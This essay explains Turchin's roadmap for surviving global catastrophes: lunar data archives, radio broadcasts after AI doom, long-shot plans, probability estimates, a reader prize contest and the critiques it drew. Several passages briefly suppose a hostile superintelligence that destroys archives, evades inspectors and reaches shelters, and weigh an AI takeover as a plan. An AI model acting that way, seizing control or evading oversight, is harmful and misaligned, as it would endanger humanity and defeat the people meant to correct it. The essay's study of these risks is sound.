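If nobody survives, someone else would have to bring humans back. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) identifies two periods when a new civilization might find a message. The first is around 10,000 years from now, if some humans survive and their descendants rebuild. The second is around 100 million years from now, if humans die out and other animals evolve intelligence. A date in between is less likely because the catastrophe would have to kill humans but spare the other great apes. Complex life on Earth has perhaps 600 million years left, which Turchin and Denkenberger think should be long enough for another intelligent species to evolve.

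Underground stores on Earth could serve the first period, since caves can preserve remains for about a million years. Over 100 million years, erosion and plate movement would destroy most traces of humanity on Earth, but the Moon's surface changes much more slowly.

The message should contain at least 100 GB. The text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 10 GB and one human genome about 700 MB. Because people's genomes are 99.9% alike, the senders could store thousands of them as lists of differences. They would also include books, scientific data, films and recordings of how people raise children. Turchin and Denkenberger think recreating humans would be ethical only if the finders restored human culture too.

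Digital data could probably last for hundreds of millions of years under a few metres of lunar soil. Biological samples would have to stay below 77 kelvin (−196°C), which is possible only in craters that never receive sunlight. Turchin and Denkenberger favour Shackleton crater at the south pole, but by their own figures it is slightly too warm, at 88–90 kelvin. Hermite, near the north pole, is as cold as 26 kelvin. They have little hope that frozen embryos would remain viable even there, although scientists might still learn from them.

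The plan also needs a beacon on the surface so that someone can find the buried archive. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest an obviously artificial figure made of craters or trenches that points to the store. Each crater would have to be about 500 metres across for astronomers on Earth to see it through a one-metre telescope. Making one would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousands of tons. One-ton projectiles could make craters 5 to 10 metres wide, but a new civilization would probably notice these only after it reached space. By then it might already face the dangers described in the message.

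Those warnings are part of a bargain in which the finders would recreate humans from the DNA. In exchange, they would receive scientific records and an account of how humanity died out, which might help them avoid the same fate. A recorder on the Moon could add about 100 kilobytes of news a day until transmissions from Earth stopped. Turchin and Denkenberger call this an "acausal" deal because the two sides can never negotiate and each has to reason about what the other would do. They compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, because the finders could take the information and leave humanity extinct. The senders would therefore have to persuade them in advance that humans wanted to return and would be safe to have around.

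A first attempt would be fairly cheap, since sending up to 1 kg, with less than 1 TB of data, on an already planned lander would cost around $1 million. But Turchin and Denkenberger call the chances of success from such a single message "minuscule" because it would most likely be lost. Their full plan also depends on the right kind of catastrophe, a new civilization, an archive that survives, and finders who are able and willing to recreate humans.

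Bringing humans back might also be worth much less than saving the only civilization there was, because the finders would already be a civilization that could settle the galaxy. The message would be worth more if it helped the finders avoid extinction, so the warnings may be more important than the DNA. Turchin and Denkenberger do not claim that their plan is a better use of money than other work on existential risk. In the 2015 article, Turchin suggests that such projects could also draw attention to the risks.

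### If AI causes the extinction

The Moon plan mostly assumes a catastrophe that happens before anyone builds advanced AI. Turchin and Denkenberger reason that if a new civilization can evolve at all, the disaster left much of life intact, so it probably involved simpler technology. They use this to reassure the finders that the archive is safe to open. The plan may not work after a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, because a hostile superintelligence could outlive humanity, prevent any successor from evolving, and destroy the archive.

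The LessWrong post *Plan E for AI Doom*, in which E stands for extinction, tries to address this case. It rejects burying archives on the Moon because a superintelligence could sweep the Solar System and reach anything that humans could reach. It instead proposes broadcasting a self-explanatory record of humanity by radio until the last transmitter shuts down, since nothing can overtake a signal that has already left. A friendly civilization might receive the record and reconstruct humans, or at least learn what they valued. The post also proposes preparing pain relief and other ways to reduce suffering at the end.

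The broadcast avoids the problem of confiscation, but its range is limited. One commenter guessed that present technology could reach a few targets between 1,000 and a million light years away, and did not expect any aliens to be that close. Another imagined a friendly civilization with receivers spread across whole galaxies. This commenter used language models to estimate that $10 million and two years of broadcasting might then deliver about 100 GB, but the models' answers varied widely. A third commenter, also using a language model, concluded that the broadcast would need a large share of the world's power output and a known recipient. The author accepted that signal strength might make the idea unworkable and wanted someone to do proper calculations.

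Another difficulty is that people would have to start broadcasting before they knew whether the AI was hostile, and so before they knew that they had nothing to lose. Plan E also risks attracting dangerous aliens. Turchin and Denkenberger count avoiding this risk as an advantage of their own scheme, which addresses its message to Earth's future inhabitants.

### Real lunar archives

Several groups have tried to send archives into space. The Arch Mission, which makes long-lasting libraries, put a disc of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels into orbit around the Sun in 2018. The Israeli lander Beresheet was carrying a much larger Arch library when it crashed on the Moon in April 2019. Another was lost in January 2024, when the American lander Peregrine leaked fuel and burned up in the Earth's atmosphere. The following month, Intuitive Machines landed its Odysseus probe near the Moon's south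 pole with an archive on board, although the probe tipped over.

These missions carried their archives as small extra payloads, as in the cheapest version of Turchin and Denkenberger's plan, but did not bury the archives or build a beacon. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that small meteorites would destroy a lander on the surface within roughly 10 million years, only a tenth of the time until their second period. Lunar Mission One, a British project to drill 20 to 100 metres into the Moon and leave an archive in the hole, was closer to the full plan, but by 2018 it was struggling to raise money.

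In *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022) propose a different use for a lunar archive. People already living on the Moon could use its records, updated by laser from Earth, to rebuild after a catastrophe on Earth. The archive would not need a beacon or storage that lasts millions of years, but the settlement would have to survive without supplies from Earth. On Turchin's map, the proposal would fit more naturally under Plan B.

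### Plan D: improbable ideas

The main entries under Plan D on the 2017 map are:

- **Rescue by aliens or simulators.** Aliens might save humanity, or if the world is a computer simulation, the people running it might step in. A related suggestion is to live interesting lives so that they don't switch it off.
- **Quantum immortality.** If every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, at least one observer will always survive somewhere. Everyone in the other branches would still die.
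- **Manipulating the doomsday argument.** According to this argument, people alive now are unlikely to be among the very first humans, so there probably won't be vastly more people in the future. Humanity could resolve to create huge numbers of people if a certain disaster began. The disaster would then imply that people today are improbably early, which supposedly makes it less likely to happen. The idea comes from a thought experiment by Bostrom.
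- **A random strategy.** If some shared mistake destroyed every earlier civilization in space, behaving unpredictably might help humanity avoid it.

The 2017 map puts messages to aliens under Plan C, as a way to preserve information about humanity. In the 2018 table they are the only entry under Plan D, where Turchin describes them as requests for help. The placement differs because the messages serve different purposes. Under Plan C they are traces for aliens to find after humanity has died out, while a request for help works only if aliens hear it and arrive in time.

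### The plans Turchin rejects

Turchin's main categories of bad plan are reducing the population, deliberately returning to simpler technology, causing a small disaster to prevent a larger one, and abandoning research on existential risk. He also counts hoping for the best as a bad plan.

Turchin lists ideas he opposes because the map is meant to include every idea. A complete list also makes it harder to present one of them as a neglected solution, since readers can see that he has already considered and rejected it.

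The boundary between good and bad plans is not always clear. International bans on dangerous technology and freezes on risky projects belong to Plan A, while "relinquishment of dangerous science" is a bad plan. The difference may be scope, since a ban can cover a single technology. In the 2018 paper, Turchin argues against broader restrictions on the grounds that giving up technology would also prevent space colonization, which is part of Plan B. But he doesn't say how many bans would turn a good plan into a bad one.

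## The odds Turchin gave each plan, and how readers responded

Turchin expects even the good plans to fail most of the time. In 2015 he gave each one a chance of success:

| Plan | Chance of success | Turchin's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| International control | 10% | Needs nothing fundamentally new, but people are bad at uniting, and forcing them could start a world war |
| Decentralized monitoring | 10% | Relies on new social forms that are a little utopian |
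| Friendly AI | 10% | May be impossible, carries its own risks, and can't stop a nuclear war or engineered virus that comes first |
| Resilience | 1% | Mostly helps other plans |
| Space colonization | 1% | Not possible soon, and creates new dangers |
| Plan B (shelters) | 1% | Large shelters are expensive and easy to destroy, small ones are vulnerable, and nobody knows which disaster to build for |
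| Plans C and D | 0.001% | Chances are "almost symbolic" |

Each figure is the chance that the plan would prevent a global catastrophe if it were the only plan carried out and catastrophe were otherwise certain. For example, if ten worlds were heading for disaster and each tried only international control, about one would escape. This definition suits Plan A better than the others. For Plans B and C, the figure presumably means the chance that humanity survives or returns, since a bunker doesn't prevent a catastrophe and a time capsule is useful only after everyone has died.

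Turchin calls international control the most likely plan to succeed, yet he gives two others the same 10 percent. He seems to be using the percentages only to group the plans roughly by likelihood. When a reader asked how he had arrived at the probabilities in *A map typology of human extinction risks*, his chart of the dangers themselves, he answered that they were "more or less arbitrary". He wanted them to show that the risks were high and growing, with a total of around 50 percent to match earlier authors. By his account, John Leslie had estimated 30 percent over 200 years and Martin Rees 50 percent over 100 years. Turchin explained that extinction is a unique event with no observers afterwards, so a probability can only show how much someone would bet on one scenario relative to another.

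In the 2018 paper, Turchin gave "some version of Plan A" a 10 percent chance, Plan B 1 percent and Plan C less than 0.01 percent, on the same two conditions. He gave no figure for Plan D. If he meant the chance that at least one version of Plan A succeeds, he had become more pessimistic, since three independent routes at 10 percent each would together give 27 percent. If he meant the chance for each version, his view had not changed. Plan B stayed at 1 percent even though it now included resilience and space colonization.

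### What the odds add up to

Turchin does not combine his estimates, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose humanity carried out the six plans with a 2015 estimate of at least 1 percent, and each succeeded or failed independently. The chance that all six fail would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 71 percent, leaving about a 29 percent chance that at least one works. Plan B accounts for only 0.7 percentage points of that 29 percent, and Plans C and D together would add just over a thousandth of a point.

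In 2015 Turchin estimated a 50 percent risk of a global catastrophe this century if nobody acted. He hoped the most effective plan would cut that risk tenfold, to about 5 percent, but the six plans together would lower it only to about 35 percent. At his odds, a tenfold cut would take 22 independent plans, each with a 10 percent chance of success.

The plans are not independent, however, because a single cause could defeat several of them at once. A hostile AI, for example, could evade international inspectors, outwit citizens' networks and reach people in bunkers or on Mars. In the worst case, the weaker plans would succeed only where a stronger one had already succeeded, so all six together would have a 10 percent chance and the risk would fall only to 45 percent. In the best case, each plan would work in different circumstances, so the chances would add up to 33 percent and the risk would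 fall to about 34 percent, still far above the level Turchin hoped for.

Turchin estimated each plan's odds as if no other plan were under way, so the total leaves out any effects the plans have on each other. He expects some plans to help others, which could raise the total. Resilience would support every other plan, international control could protect people until strong AI arrived, and shelters, space colonies and time capsules could draw attention to the risks. He also expects the routes of Plan A to compete for power over the Earth, which would lower the total. He gives no figure for either effect.

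### How to choose among the plans

In 2018 Turchin proposed judging a plan by how much it changes the total probability of catastrophe for each dollar spent. This depends on three things:

- **Chance of success:** how likely the plan is to work if someone carries it out.
- **Opportunity cost:** how likely it is to stop other plans from working.
- **Collateral risk:** how likely it is to cause a global catastrophe itself. A nanoshield could malfunction, for example, and the launch of a Friendly AI could begin a war between AIs.

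Turchin lists other considerations that affect whether decision-makers would adopt a plan, including its price, how long it takes, how many deaths it would cause, whether it would also prevent smaller disasters, and how strong the proof is that it would work. He suggests converting these into a single probability that the plan goes ahead.

Turchin doesn't score any plan on all these criteria, and his published percentages can't replace such a score. They are based on the assumption that catastrophe is certain without a plan, in which case a dangerous plan can't make matters worse. A more realistic baseline can reverse the ranking. Suppose the risk is 50 percent, and an AI takeover would prevent a tenth of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen but cause one in a tenth of the cases that would otherwise be safe. It would remove five percentage points of risk and add five, leaving the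 total unchanged. A submarine refuge that saved humanity in one catastrophe out of a hundred, without adding any danger, would lower the risk of extinction by half a point. So Plan B could be the better choice in some situations, as Turchin accepts, even with a tenth of Plan A's chance of success.

Turchin describes three strategies for combining plans. The first is to put all effort into one plan because it seems better than all the others together, as Yudkowsky does with Friendly AI. The second is a multilevel defence, in which people work on every plan at once. This makes sense if the plans are about equally promising and separate groups can fund them. The third is a "synergic" combination, in which parts of one plan help with another.

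Turchin's example of synergy is Elon Musk's projects. As Turchin interprets them, Musk's Plan A was to make AI safe through OpenAI, enhance people with brain implants from Neuralink, and address global warming with electric cars and solar power. Musk's Plan B was a colony of a million people on Mars. His first Falcon Heavy rocket carried the Arch Mission's disc into space, which Turchin counts as a small piece of Plan C. The projects could share technology and help fund one another.

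Turchin had doubts about this combination. He cites Bostrom, who questioned whether openness and human enhancement are the best ways to make AI safe. A Mars colony would be expensive and fragile, would protect people from few dangers, and could lead to international conflict. The disc would have been safer on the Moon, and a later civilization would be more likely to find it there. Even so, Turchin thought humanity could combine Musk's projects with his own preferred plan.

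### A plan with no one to carry it out

Musk could at least decide what his own companies did, but Turchin admits that his roadmap "has no agent". Individuals and states have to find their own place in it because humanity is not united. There is also no one to choose among the three strategies. Without a world government or a superintelligent AI, he expects competing groups to each pursue the plan they prefer. This would produce something like a multilevel defence, but with gaps wherever no group had a reason to act.

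Turchin had already written in 2015 that humanity did not have a good plan, since all the options were risky and nobody knew how to carry them out. He argued that some plan is still better than none, because people can improve an existing plan and even an imperfect one might delay a catastrophe or make it less likely. The first reason is convincing, because critics need something definite to criticize. The second applies only to plans that lower the risk on balance, and Turchin warns that both world government and Friendly AI could fail catastrophically.

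Astral Codex Ten makes a similar case for the *AI 2040* scenario as a minimum standard. Anyone who proposes an AI policy should be able to describe where it leads and whether the result would be at least as good. The post also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. That is a good reason to write plans before anyone is willing to adopt them, but it favours plans that a government could use. *AI 2040* is closer to that than the roadmap because it assigns the main tasks to the United States and China.

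### The prize contest

Turchin called his LessWrong contest an experiment in "reverse crowdfunding". He offered $50 from a $500 fund for each prevention method not yet on the map, and kept the contest open until the end of 2015. Ideas had to be new, rational and consistent with modern science. If several people had the same idea, the first to post it would win. Turchin also said he might make contributors co-authors.

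At $50 each, the 21 crowdsourced ideas on the map would have cost $1,050, about twice the fund, and Turchin told one reader that he had already spent his prize budget twice. The money came from selling art. He noticed that he now had a conflict of interest, because he wanted the map to include as much as possible, but owning the prize fund gave him a reason to be stingy.

Turchin changed some readers' ideas considerably before adding them to the map. One reader proposed that a global army should execute anyone responsible for a catastrophe, along with their family. Turchin replied that the catastrophe would kill them all anyway, so people who ignored that prospect would ignore the punishment too. But the suggestion gave him the idea of an international law that would punish people for raising existential risks and reward them for finding or reducing those risks. He gave the reader a prize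 and included such a law on the 2017 map. Readers also suggested teaching schoolchildren about existential risk and slowing dangerous work with "piles of bureaucracy", and the map includes both.

One contributor, who admitted to posting twice without reading all of the map, doubted that the contest was a good way to improve it. This reader had looked up global catastrophic risk on Wikipedia, thought of solutions and then checked whether the map included them. The first several were missing, whereas other people's suggestions seemed to stay close to what was already there. According to a further comment, money motivates people to do repetitive tasks but makes them worse at finding insightful ideas, and Turchin should collect the easy suggestions for free before paying for any.

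The Wikipedia experiment counts against the map's claim to completeness, but it also suggests that the contest helped find gaps. One weakness of the rules was that people could win prizes only for adding entries, not for showing that an existing entry would not work. In *A map typology of human extinction risks*, Turchin says that the prizes really helped him improve the roadmap. He offered none for the map of risks because he didn't want to encourage people to be too creative about new dangers.

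### Readers' objections

The most fundamental criticism was about how the map was organized. One reader wanted Turchin to start from the ways complex systems go wrong, such as escalation, fixes that backfire, and the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a resource they share. The reader also wanted the map to link each plan to the risks it addressed and the new ones it might create. Turchin replied that red boxes under one branch of Plan A already showed some of the new risks. He accepted that a map of systems or a tree of scenarios was possible, and said this reader was the first to suggest building the map on completely different principles. But he didn't see how anyone could fix the world's systems without controlling most of the world, which led back to Plan A.

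The reader found the idea of needing such control "extremely dangerous" and asked how local communities could become more resilient instead. The discussion turned to whether people could control risks without a central power, as bitcoin works without a central bank. Local police and health authorities might each watch their own area, but it was unclear how they would stop a rogue state from building a doomsday weapon. The reader suggested that scientists could predict which research was dangerous without needing a central authority, but that enforcement would still need one. Scattered groups, like a better version of the hacker collective Anonymous, might then keep that authority in check. Local police and Anonymous both appear in the decentralized branch of the 2017 map.

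Others disagreed about how far to decentralize. One commenter blamed centralization on planners' conceit about how much they know, and wanted taxpayers to choose where their taxes go. Another strongly opposed spreading dangerous biotechnology. Turchin had just accepted a proposal for local "bio-hack" groups that would teach people to work safely. This reader pointed out how many people cut their fingers with table saws at home, and argued that if anyone could make a pandemic in a garage, no amount of education would be enough. This is a serious objection to putting citizen monitoring and citizen biotechnology in the same branch, because monitoring is a safeguard, while citizen biotechnology gives more people access to the danger.

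One reader proposed prediction markets, where the prices of bets on future events indicate how likely those events are. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, so the markets would cover severe but survivable disasters and help people decide what to prepare for. Turchin rejected the markets because he thought most people had strange ideas about existential risk that would dominate the prices. He gave the reader a prize for the other half of the proposal, preparing for the most probable catastrophe. He thought that meant refuges against pandemics, since a pandemic now seemed more of a risk than nuclear war.

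Other readers made the more technical objection that few serious traders would bet on a nuclear war happening within a year, and those betting against it would earn almost nothing for being right. A defender of prediction markets answered that organizers could pay interest on deposits and subsidize trading, and that markets run for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, seemed to have handled unlikely events reasonably well. Even if that is right, prices for survivable disasters would be of little use in estimating the risk from a hostile AI, which may not cause a smaller disaster first as a warning.

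One commenter called the map "comprehensive" and thought it had "the makings of a good resource", but said it needed polish and links to further reading. The same commenter complained that Plan A included some things that would merely be good or cool, such as mining other planets. Turchin replied that he had added it for people who saw running out of resources as the main danger, and that he did not think it would be useful without nanotechnology. The 2017 map does not include the mining entry.

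This commenter also advised Turchin to remove the dates, because AI could arrive much sooner or much later than the map suggested and precise dates would convey false confidence. The commenter suggested replacing them with labels based on how many steps remained before a project became possible. Turchin called the point "really important" but did not remove the dates until 2018.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called the article great and very comprehensive, and recommended adding alternative foods, which would be much cheaper than stockpiles. Turchin agreed, and the 2017 map lists independent food production with a credit to Denkenberger.

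### Later use

The roadmap's most visible influence is on Turchin's own work. Eleven later posts link to Turchin's contest announcement. Ten of them present his other maps or his paper on islands, and the other, from 2016, is about making civilization more robust. The eleven posts scored between 9 and 21 points, which suggests a small but friendly readership. Links are an incomplete measure of influence, since people can use a map without linking to it.

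Some later writers have returned to the same questions without building on the roadmap. *Plan E for AI Doom* asked whether anyone had really considered what would still be useful if extinction by AI were inevitable, and invited readers to point out earlier attempts. Turchin had been collecting ideas for what to leave behind after extinction since at least 2015, though not specifically for extinction by AI.

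*We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for plans that cover all the main possibilities before going into detail on any one of them. Turchin had tried to do this for extinction risks in general. The post names *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, as the broadest plan published so far. Barnett and Scher consider four possible futures for AI and set out the conditions under which each could end well. According to the post, they prefer a future in which governments build the ability to switch AI development off and then halt it, which depends on the fewest conditions. Readers can check a list of conditions more thoroughly than a single estimate of 10 percent, because they can dispute each condition separately and see which ones several plans share.
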